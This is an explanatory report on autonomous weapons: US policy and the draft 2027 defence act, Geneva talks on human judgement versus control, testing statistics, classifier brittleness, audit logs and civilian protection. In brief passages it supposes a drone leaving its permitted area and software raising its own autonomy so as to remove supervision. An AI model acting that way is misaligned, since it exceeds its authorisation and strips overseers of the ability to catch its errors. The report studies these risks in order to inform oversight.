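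Anthropic, whose AI models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, argued in a dispute with the department in early 2026 that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

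### The draft defence act for 2027

A secretary of defense can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can rewrite a statute. The Senate committee's draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, together with the review process of 2023. It would also explain the phrase in more detail than the directive does. As the Arms Control Association summarises the draft, a system would have to:

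- allow human operators to supervise it
- give them a way to intervene or end an operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that make manual control possible
- supply its controllers with adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its independent testing office would check that systems work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

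The draft's human-oversight provision, which Small Wars Journal attributes to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, would stop a new directive from dropping human judgement or the means to intervene. The journal writes that the provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping humans involved in the "kill chain", but this is only partly right, because a supervisor on the loop could satisfy both requirements and the listed provisions do not require anyone to approve each target. The requirement for a means of intervention could matter more in practice than the one for human judgement, because a munition that keeps flying after losing its radio link might not satisfy it.

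The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. The House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight, according to *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such requirements. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a separate bill in July to put human oversight into federal law.

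According to Just Security in August, the final act was increasingly likely to include substantive rules on military AI. The matter was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include them. The committee's text becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides his veto.

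### Human judgement or human control

Governments have discussed similar wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.

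States agreed on responsibility but not on what the human must do. At the group's March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that would apply from design through to use. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute.

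A commander can exercise full judgement before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, but control depends on whether people can predict what the weapon will do, limit it or stop it. The American wording therefore suits weapons that act alone after launch. "Good faith" also shifts attention to the commander's state of mind, so an honest but badly informed decision might meet the standard.

The United States defends its position by arguing that existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also argues that a fixed standard would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore such standards, and that people remain accountable in any case.

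Two US allies take different approaches. Since 2022, British policy has treated weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. Australia told the Geneva talks in 2019 that it keeps weapons within limits through a "system of control" that combines legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures.

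| Wording | Who uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Directive 3000.09 | How much judgement is enough, and at what point |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | US delegation in Geneva | Whether anyone can affect the weapon after launch |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | What kind of involvement counts |
| "System of control" | Australia | Whether strict control at one stage can make up for little at another |
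| "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Many states in the Geneva talks | What control means for a weapon already in flight |

Suppose a commander launches a munition to search ten square kilometres of desert for an hour and attack any tank of a certain type. Under the American wording, this is probably acceptable if the commander had good reason to believe that only enemy tanks were there. An Australian reviewer would look at the whole chain, from testing to rules of engagement, and might also accept it. Under the British formula or the one that uses "control", it depends on whether limits on time, area and target type count as involvement or control. Many supporters of human control would say they do, so the two camps may disagree less about some weapons than their wording suggests. They would probably disagree about the same munition searching a town for three days.

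The convention's review conference met in November 2026 to decide what should come next. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

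The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

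The mandate now covers drafting an instrument, but the states that opposed a treaty can still block one in 2028. Until then, the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and no treaty adds a rule about the human role.

### A fixed line or a case-by-case assessment

These disputes over wording come from a more basic disagreement. Some people think certain decisions to use force should stay with humans no matter how well machines perform. Others would assess each system in the setting where a military plans to use it.

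Much of the case for a fixed line rests on human dignity. Representative Don Beyer, one of the lawmakers behind the bipartisan bill, said that no machine should have the power "to decide to kill a human being on its own", Axios reports. The argument is that a soldier can recognize a target as a person and hold fire, as Paul Scharre's squad did with the girl in Afghanistan. A machine compares sensor readings with a target profile and, if they match, kills someone without anybody having considered whether that person should die.

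Ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, which is a difficulty for the argument from dignity. An artillery crew, for example, rarely sees its victims. Supporters of a fixed line can reply that the crew at least chose a place and a moment. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The reply is fair, but it makes the user's ignorance the problem, so a weapon with tight limits on time and area would be not much worse than a shell. Dignity therefore seems to support a ban on unpredictable weapons better than a ban on all autonomous ones.

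A second worry is accountability. Under the US position, responsibility never passes to the machine, so a person must always answer for an attack, but it's possible that nobody is at fault. A conviction for a war crime normally requires intent, knowledge or something close to them. If a commander uses a tested and approved weapon as instructed and it destroys a school bus, an officer may be responsible for the attack without anyone being guilty of a crime. The same can happen when a conventional bomb malfunctions, and few people want to ban bombs for that reason. But malfunctions are exceptions, whereas an autonomous weapon selects targets in normal operation, so it could cause many more wrongful deaths for which no court can find a culpable person.

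Proportionality is harder still for a machine, because expected civilian deaths and military gain have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people a blast would kill, but it cannot derive the value of destroying a bridge from sensor data, because that value depends on a plan that may have changed an hour ago. If programmers assign the bridge a value in advance, they are making the proportionality judgement themselves, without knowing the circumstances. This hardly matters for an interceptor over the open sea, because a commander can establish beforehand that almost no civilians are at risk, but in a city the assigned value could be wrong within minutes.

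The main argument against a fixed line is that the need for human input depends on the setting. In the Lieber Institute's comparison, a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less of it than a loitering munition in a city. If a ship's crew had to approve each shot against a volley of missiles, some missiles might get through. And if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a rule that kept the decision with soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths. Trump's memorandum includes a version of this argument, claiming that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. It provides no evidence for this claim, which has to be shown for each system and type of operation.

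Critics of a fixed line also complain that "meaningful" and "control" have no agreed meaning. Both words are vague, but so is the American term "appropriate", which the Arms Control Association notes has lacked a clear definition.

Some proposals draw the line by target instead of by human role. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has a similar proposal. A ban on targeting people would still allow automatic missile defence, which answers much of the argument that some decisions must be made faster than humans can make them. But it would not cover weapons that attack tanks, even though these also kill the crews. That gap is strange if the concern is dignity, but since tanks rarely carry civilians, it makes sense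 if the aim is to protect them.

A clear ban is also harder to erode in wartime than a system of case-by-case assessment. Such assessment relies on officials who may be under pressure to field the weapon, and the Pentagon reveals little about the results of its reviews. But outsiders cannot easily verify a rule about what software may do, so a state that obeys it cannot be sure that its enemies do. States have accepted this uncertainty for nuclear launch because leaving the decision to a human puts them at little disadvantage. They have more reason to fear it in a fast exchange of missiles or drones.

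### Whether judgement and control are enough

The munition in the desert also offers a test of CNA's claim that human judgement and human control are not enough, even together.

A commander may study an area carefully before launching a weapon that nobody can recall. If a column of ambulances then drives into the area, the commander has exercised judgement but cannot stop the attack. An operator who supervises thirty munitions with a live picture and a working abort button has technical control, but exercises hardly any judgement if they let every attack go ahead. An operator with only one munition and plenty of time may think carefully and be able to stop the attack, but still let it go ahead because someone has corrupted the target data and the screen labels an ambulance as a tank.

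The last case supports the CNA claim. Records of where the data came from, which the study treats as a separate dimension, might have prevented the attack, while more thought by the operator probably would not have. But this conclusion depends on a narrow definition of control. A proponent of "meaningful" human control could reply that an operator with false information never had it. If control includes reliable data, adequate testing and trained operators, it covers most of the thirteen dimensions by definition, and the disagreement is partly about words. CNA's version is still more useful to an engineer, who can check where data came from more easily than whether control is meaningful.

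Judgement and control can both be necessary even if they are not sufficient. A state could accept all thirteen dimensions and still require a person to approve every attack on human beings. Its commanders would have to meet that requirement before the other questions mattered.

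## What the system can do and how well it has been tested

Where law and policy allow a commander to transfer a decision to an autonomous system, the next step is to examine the system itself. Its characteristics determine which mistakes it can make, and tests give some idea of how often it makes them. The possible mistakes and their frequency both change as operators adjust settings, developers update software, and war produces conditions that nobody tested.

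### An adjustable degree of autonomy

One of the thirteen dimensions is whether people can change how much the system does without them. Stumborg and colleagues argue that more autonomy can increase the risk of an unintended result, and that tolerance for risk changes during an operation. They would therefore reduce autonomy when tolerance is low and increase it when tolerance is high.

The adjustment can apply to a whole mission or to a single function. For example, the commander of an uncrewed armed patrol boat might let it steer and avoid collisions by itself, require an operator to confirm each identification, and lock the weapon completely. If the boat also hunts for mines, that mission could have its own settings. Another question in the study is whether an operator can take over only the functions that use force while the machine continues to navigate. This would keep much of the benefit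 of automation, since steering takes up most of the hours at sea, and would give the operator control of the weapon, which accounts for most of the legal risk.

Operators can make these changes by hand, or planners can write rules for them in advance, such as tying them to the US military's alert level. Stumborg and colleagues also consider letting the system itself select the lowest degree of autonomy that will accomplish the mission. This is harder to justify, because if the software overestimates how much autonomy it needs, it could remove the supervision that might catch the error. Letting the software lower its own autonomy but never raise it would be safer, but could still leave a ship undefended during an attack.

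Another question is whether people can reduce a platform's autonomy when it carries more ammunition. If the software mistakes a type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, a drone with one missile can make this mistake once, while a drone with twenty can attack every such vehicle on a road before anyone notices. The number of weapons is only a rough measure of the danger. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues also count the type of payload in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, since a cluster munition endangers a wider area than a munition with a small blast. A commander could also limit the damage by requiring a new approval after every shot.

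The study would also allow a reduction in autonomy when enemy action, the environment or a malfunction puts the system at greater risk. Humans can supervise the system more closely after many malfunctions, but not when an enemy jams the radio link. A boat that has lost its link can be made less autonomous only by restricting what it may do, for instance with onboard software that locks the weapon.

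Adjustable settings make testing harder too. A system with five functions and three settings for each has 243 possible combinations, and testers who try only the most likely ones will know little about the rest.

### Brittleness and unfamiliar objects

Software is brittle if it performs well on the kind of input its developers prepared it for and fails abruptly on anything else. Stumborg and colleagues found concern about brittleness throughout the literature. They point out that war makes the problem worse, because enemies deliberately push technology beyond its design limits.

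A simple image classifier shows how such a failure happens. Suppose engineers train one on thousands of pictures of tanks, lorries and buses. For each new picture, it gives each of the three types a score. The scores add up to 100%, and there is no score for "none of these". If the camera picks up a combine harvester, the software still has to divide 100% among the three types, and it may well give 95% to "tank". That score reflects only how much better "tank" fits than the other two labels, so it can be high even when none of the labels fits.

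This weakens a safeguard that appears several times in the CNA list, a minimum confidence level that the system must reach before it can act without approval. If the camera sees a real bus in poor light, the scores will probably be close together and the safeguard will work. But the harvester could easily get a score above the minimum.

Engineers try to fill this gap with out-of-distribution detection, a separate check of how closely an input resembles the training data. One common method compares the software's internal measurements of a new picture with those of the training pictures, and flags the new picture if it differs too much from all of them. The system can then hold fire or refer the case to an operator.

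Engineers have to decide how unfamiliar an object must be before the system's check flags it to an operator. Suppose a drone encounters 1,000 objects in a day, 20 of them of unfamiliar types. The check flags 90% of the unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. Operators would receive 67 alerts, 49 of them false, and the check would miss two unfamiliar objects. A more sensitive check would catch more unfamiliar objects but also produce more false alerts, and tired operators might start to dismiss alerts.

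The check also doesn't help much when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar situation. A tank on display outside a museum looks very much like the training pictures. Stumborg and colleagues raise a related problem when they ask whether a system can seek guidance if its programming indicates an attack while the political situation is "completely benign". To do that, the system would need information about the world that cameras don't supply.

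### Self-monitoring and learning after release

For self-monitoring, the CNA list covers whether a system can report malfunctions, switch to a backup after damage, and detect both sharp and gradual changes in its own performance. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but salt that slowly builds up on a lens is harder because each picture looks almost the same as the one before. The monitoring software needs something independent to compare the picture with, such as a second camera. It is also much better at finding broken parts than bad decisions, because a classifier can label a harvester as a tank while every component is working as designed.

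Some systems can also change their behaviour after release by learning from what they encounter. Blanchard and colleagues note that this may improve performance but makes the system less predictable. Training on new material can also damage old skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. In either case, the weapon no longer runs the software that was tested.

Stumborg and colleagues raise several possible rules for whether a system may learn once it has control of a decision, but do not choose one. Some of their questions suggest forbidding it. Others suggest allowing it if the system consults an operator before changing its behaviour, or holds back any new behaviour until an operator has evaluated it. They also consider whether new data might overwrite the original software, in which case testers would have to repeat their work.

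Withholding new behaviour until it has been tested seems the best compromise for weapons. Drones could record what they encounter, developers could retrain a copy of the software at a base, and testers could check the copy before release. This takes time, so an enemy who changes camouflage every week may stay ahead of the updates.

The rule need not be equally strict for every function. Blanchard and colleagues treat unpredictability as a matter of degree and argue that a highly unpredictable system may be acceptable if it can do very little harm. By this reasoning, a commander might let a drone learn how to save fuel in strong winds but not what to attack.

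### What a clean test record proves

A weapon that has never failed a test can still have a considerable failure rate. Suppose testers run *n* trials and see no failure. If every trial has the same probability *p* of failure and no trial affects another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

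(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon has had no failures in testing, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, because a weapon that fails 1% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 300. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone cannot show this.

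With a 1% failure rate per engagement, the chance of at least one failure over 60 engagements is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 60 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

A commander would need about 3,500 trials without a failure to be confident that this chance is below 5%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If developers then correct the software, the count should, strictly speaking, start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

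The trials also have to cover the conditions of use. If testers divide 300 trials equally among ten combinations of terrain and weather, each combination gets 30, and the bound for each is 10%. Stumborg and colleagues describe the same difficulty: they want tests to balance depth, breadth and complexity, but accept that nobody can test exhaustively along all three, because a system that can respond differently to the same input has a practically infinite number of configurations.

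Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the alternative. One question in the study is whether anyone has set a threshold that accounts for how crewed systems perform and the risk of having no autonomous system. If human crews made the same kind of error in 3% of engagements, a bound of 1% would be a good reason to use the machine, provided crews and machines faced similar conditions.

Tests can also reveal that a capable system does things nobody authorised. For example, a surveillance drone might leave its permitted area to get a better view of a target.

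### Which assumptions break in war

The calculation assumes that the engagements resemble the trials. In war, the enemy chooses many of the conditions and has an incentive to choose those in which the weapon fails. Civilians may also be present in numbers and places that no test range reproduces. In those conditions, a bound calculated from range trials is weak evidence of the failure rate in battle.

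It also assumes that failures are independent, but a hundred drones with the same software share its flaws. If all of them mistake harvesters for tanks, there may be no failures for months and then dozens during the harvest. At the same average rate, clustering makes it less likely that any failure happens, but more likely that several happen together. The 45% figure might therefore overstate the chance of an accident and understate how bad the accident would be. The tests have a similar problem, since 300 runs of nearly the same scenario provide much less information than 300 different ones.

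The weapon also has to stay the same, but in war it gets damaged, wears out and receives updates. Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. Testers on a range know what every target is, but after a real strike the force may record a destroyed harvester as a destroyed tank, which makes the weapon's apparent failure rate too low.

Simulation lets testers run many more trials. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads an independent office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director writes that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and that simulation can partly make up for this, but that testers must keep comparing the simulations with physical tests. Thirty thousand simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit only on the failure rate inside the simulator.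 If the simulated harvesters look unrealistic, the real rate could be far higher.

### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Official assessments show that the Pentagon still lacks much of what it needs to test autonomy. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, calls for ranges where several unmanned systems can operate together safely, with the radio frequencies and instruments to record what they do. It recommends a "credible synthetic range" for autonomous systems, which would connect their real hardware and software to simulated conditions. It also calls for more experts in software integration and data analysis to measure the risk of AI systems. Rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them, so even a good simulator may simulate outdated enemy weapons.

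*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI-enabled systems as still emerging.

DOT&E has made some progress. It has worked with specialists in maritime autonomous systems to identify what facilities they need and to develop test methods. According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024, the office had also finished handling comments on a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which it expected to publish by early fiscal 2025.

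The office shrank while these needs were growing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He argued that the office was slowing weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior officials replied that the Pentagon could lose critical independent oversight.

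The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later measured the change. Figures in its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare division went from 19 posts to 4, then 5. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, and GAO gives several reasons for this besides staffing.

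GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's argument. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

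Oversight is especially limited for weapons programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual purchasing steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work.

These numbers cover all weapons, and GAO does not give separate figures for autonomous ones. The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves, so the number of tests did not necessarily fall in proportion to the size of the oversight office. But the cuts probably matter more for autonomous systems than for a new truck, because testers are still working out how to test autonomy and few people have the relevant expertise. The office plans to study how cuts across the Pentagon's test workforce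 have affected its expertise in emerging technology.

An earlier GAO audit found problems with the Pentagon's rules for testing too, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The auditors said the policy did not fully reflect good practice in product development, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital copies of a system and collecting feedback from users. Repeated testing is particularly important for software that changes every few weeks. The department agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

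Outsiders may now find this harder to follow. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to the office's annual reports and oversight lists from its website, citing operational security. The files were still online on 17 August, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that republished them.

### Records before delivery and during use

Tests cannot find every fault, so investigators need records to work out what went wrong. Two of the CNA dimensions cover such records. Pre-operational audit logs end at delivery, and operational audit logs record the mission.

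Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a civilian lorry. The operational log would record the time and place, the label the software assigned to the lorry, and its confidence in that label. It would also record the operator's commands, the software version and any loss of the radio link. From this, an investigator could establish whether someone approved the attack, whether the drone had left its permitted area, and whether the software's confidence was above the commander's minimum.

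The investigator could use the software version to find the pre-operational log and check which pictures the developers used for training, who labelled them, and whether anyone changed them later. The investigator might discover that a contractor had labelled similar lorries as military vehicles. The approval documents should also record the conditions under which the approval no longer holds, so that a commander who ignored them could not blame the developer.

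The two logs are much more useful together. The operational log alone would show that the software misidentified the lorry, but not where the error came from. Investigators with only the pre-operational log might find bad labels without being able to connect them to this attack.

Even with both logs, investigators may not be able to explain the decision. Stumborg and colleagues want them to be able to trace each decision back to the sensor data, commands, algorithms and training data behind it. With a neural network, investigators could identify all of these and still not know how millions of internal values combined to produce the label "military vehicle". They could remove a shadow from the recorded picture or change its background, run it through the same software version again, and see whether the label changes. They can do this only if the drone saved the picture and the developer kept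 the old software. The study covers both the retention of old versions and whether forces keep operational logs until the time limit for prosecuting any possible crime has passed.

Expendable drones are the hardest systems to log. Stumborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that requiring operational logs from disposable unmanned systems would be difficult, if not impossible. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder. It could transmit the data first, but this takes bandwidth, can reveal its position and fails if the enemy jams the link. A sturdier recorder adds weight and cost, and an enemy might recover and study it.

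A force can still keep part of the record off the drone. The launch station can record who activated the drone, where they sent it, what targets they permitted and which software it carried. The drone could also send one picture and a few lines of data shortly before impact. The pre-operational log is unaffected, because the developer and the force keep it on the ground.

Developers would still lack data about many of the attacks. If only the drones that found no target return with full logs, those logs will contain few of the decisions that most need checking. A cheap single-use drone might also be unable to meet the record-keeping requirement in the Senate committee's draft defence act.

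## Civilians, time and area in the operating environment

A warship's automatic anti-missile gun, like a THAAD battery, is more dangerous when it shares airspace with airliners. A gun with the same software and test results tracks civilian aircraft all day in a narrow strait under an airline route, but has little to shoot at except missiles in the middle of an ocean.

Two of the thirteen CNA dimensions cover this difference. The one on protected persons and objects is largely about what the system can recognise. The one on mission duration and geographic extent is mostly about whether a plan still fits conditions after the system has run for a long time or moved elsewhere.

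### What the system has to recognise

| Protected group | What the system has to recognise | Why this is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | That a person is not taking part in the fighting | Fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection |
| Medical units | A red cross or red crescent, or medical staff at work | Mud can cover an emblem, and an enemy can misuse an ambulance to move troops |
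| Wounded, sick and shipwrecked people | That a soldier can no longer fight | A soldier who lies still may be wounded or may be taking aim |
| People surrendering | A signal, or a change in how soldiers stand and move | Soldiers who are only retreating may look much the same |

The emblem is the easiest of these to recognise, because it is a fixed shape designed to be seen. For the other groups, protection depends on what people are doing and can begin or end within seconds. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, therefore concludes that a target profile (the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack) cannot prevent unlawful attacks by itself if it is based on technical characteristics such as heat or weight.

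Surrender is probably the hardest case. CNA asks whether the system can recognize a surrender signal that all sides have agreed on in advance, surrender by enemies who have learned how to surrender to it, surrender by enemies who have not, and the changes in posture that usually accompany surrender. Its fifth question is whether the system can tell surrender from retreat. Enemies without this training are the most realistic case, since few armies would teach their soldiers how to surrender to the other side's drones. Only two of CNA's source documents dealt with surrender, so the questions are based on little earlier work.

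Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to who is a civilian. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can use civilian "patterns of life" to tell civilians from fighters. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, an earlier two-page summary, advises governments not to use AI in "signature strikes", which are attacks on unidentified people whose activity resembles that of fighters. The two positions are compatible if the system uses behaviour only as a reason to hold fire. A man who walks to the same well every morning is probably a civilian, but a man who digs beside a road at night is not necessarily a fighter, since he may be mending a pipe rather than burying a bomb.

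For most protected groups, the CNA question is whether the system can "identify and not intentionally harm" them. The word "intentionally" does not suit a machine. If software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, any resulting harm to the ambulance is unintentional, so a supplier could claim that the system meets the second half of the requirement. A maximum error rate would be clearer, as it would for the requirement to recognise a red cross.

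A force can avoid some of these problems by choosing where it uses the system. If commanders can reliably restrict it to a well-defined area that contains only enemy combatants or military objects, it matters much less whether the system recognises a school. However, soldiers in that area can still be wounded or surrender, so restricting the area works better for weapons that attack uncrewed objects.

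### How the share of civilians changes the error rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier correctly flags 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. A drone with this software passes over 20,000 objects in a desert battle zone, half of them military. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 military objects and 200 of the 10,000 civilian ones, so about 98% of its 9,700 flags are correct.

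The force then moves the drone to a town with 1,000 military objects and 19,000 civilian ones. The classifier flags 950 of the military objects and 380 of the civilian ones, so only 71% of its 1,330 flags are correct.

If *m* is the share of objects that are military, the calculation is:

share of flags that are right = 0.95*m* / (0.95*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*))

| Share of objects that are military | Military objects flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Flags that are right |
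|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 9,500 | 200 | 98% |
| One in 20 | 950 | 380 | 71% |
| One in 200 | 95 | 398 | 19% |

If the drone attacked everything it flagged, it would hit about one civilian object for every 48 military ones in the desert and two for every five in the town. Where one object in 200 is military, it would hit about four civilian objects for every military one, even though the classifier is equally accurate in all three settings.

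A commander therefore cannot decide from test results alone whether a system distinguishes well enough between military and civilian objects. The commander also needs an estimate of how many civilian objects will be in the area, which can change between a market day and the following night. For 98% of its flags in the town to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of civilian objects. To show this, testers would need almost 3,000 civilian objects in a row without a wrong flag, by the rule for clean test records.

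Adding a second check is often easier than building a better classifier. The CNA list covers whether a system can direct other sensors at an object it cannot identify confidently enough. If a second sensor with the same error rates examined everything the drone had flagged in the town, 99% of the objects that passed both checks would be military, but the force would miss about 10% of the military objects instead of 5%. These figures assume that the two sensors make mistakes independently, and two cameras whose software was trained on the same pictures would probably misidentify the same lorry.

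Whether a flag is accurate enough also depends on how it is used. A list that is 71% right is a poor basis for firing, though it may be good enough for deciding where to point a camera.

### Recognition in cluttered scenes

The invented classifier had the same 2% error rate everywhere, but real classifiers' error rates can change with the background. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with synthetic aperture radar, which produces pictures of the ground at night and through cloud. The software was trained to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in pictures taken on sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya then tested it on pictures from a factory, a built-up area and woodland.

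The software correctly identified 97% of the vehicles in new pictures from the training scenes and 23% in the unfamiliar, cluttered scenes. Guessing would correctly identify 2.5%.

Shaya found part of the reason by blanking out the vehicles. Software trained on these blanked pictures could still name the missing vehicle from the background alone 76% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 7% of the time in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar scenes, software that saw only the vehicle was correct 31% of the time, more often than software that saw the whole picture. This suggests that the background had misled the software that saw the whole picture.

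Shaya gave the software pictures of most vehicle types from the angle used in the test, but left out that angle for a few types. The software usually mistook vehicles of those few types for types it had seen from that angle. Military software that behaved the same way could label local lorries as enemy vehicles if a force had given it many pictures of enemy vehicles but few of the lorries.

The 23% comes from sorting civilian vehicles into 40 types, so it is not an error rate for distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Choosing among 40 types is harder than choosing between two groups, but the scenes were also tidier than a crowded street. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the pictures, says the team placed the vehicles at set distances from one another. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, says a usable system should also cope with partly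 hidden objects, new types of target and enemy interference.

Software also has trouble recognizing targets in footage from ordinary cameras. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available programs on new footage from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. It showed tanks, cars and people, some of them partly hidden by trees or rain. The best program had an average precision of almost 30%. This score is not the share of detections that were right, because it also falls when a program misses objects or marks their position badly. Every program performed poorly on small objects seen from the air.

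None of these programs had trained on military footage, so an army's own software should do better. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results from the air but worsened those from the ground. The researchers also counted military and civilian vehicles as one class, so their results only show how well software finds vehicles, which it must do before it can judge whether one is a lawful target.

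General-purpose AI models can misread what they see too. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small models that can interpret images directed simulated drones against intruders. Each misjudged a picture of a civilian drone at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified a civilian drone as hostile, citing its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", a description that fits many hobby drones. These examples don't establish error rates, but they show that a model can give a fluent reason for a wrong identification, which an operator may find convincing.

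### How long a risk assessment stays valid

A commander may know at launch that an area contains no civilians, but this knowledge becomes less reliable with time. Suppose civilians enter the area at an average of 0.1 arrivals an hour, or one every ten hours. If the average stays constant and arrivals do not affect one another, the chance of at least one arrival is:

1 − e^(−rate × time)

Suppose the arrival rate is 0.1 per hour, which is again an invented figure. The chance of at least one arrival is about 5% over half an hour (rate times time is 0.05) and 55% over eight hours (rate times time is 0.8).

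| Time since the area was clear | Chance that at least one civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 8 hours | 55% |
| 24 hours | 91% |

A larger area has a similar effect. If an area ten times as large has ten times as many arrivals, the chance of at least one arrival in half an hour rises from 5% to 39%. A commander can therefore let a weapon operate for longer without raising this chance by reducing the area it searches.

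The formula also works in reverse, converting an accepted risk into a time limit. A commander who accepts a 5% chance that the area is no longer clear has to check again after about 31 minutes, and one who accepts only 1% has to check after 6 minutes. This calculation is relevant to CNA's question of whether an operator's choice of target can expire during the mission, so that the operator has to select and verify targets again.

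A civilian who arrives may not be harmed, because the system might recognise them or never attack nearby. The assumption that civilians arrive at a steady average rate is also weak in wartime. Families flee together, and shelling in the next valley could bring hundreds of people into an area that had been empty for a week. A commander should therefore treat the result as a rough guide and shorten the time if fighting is moving closer.

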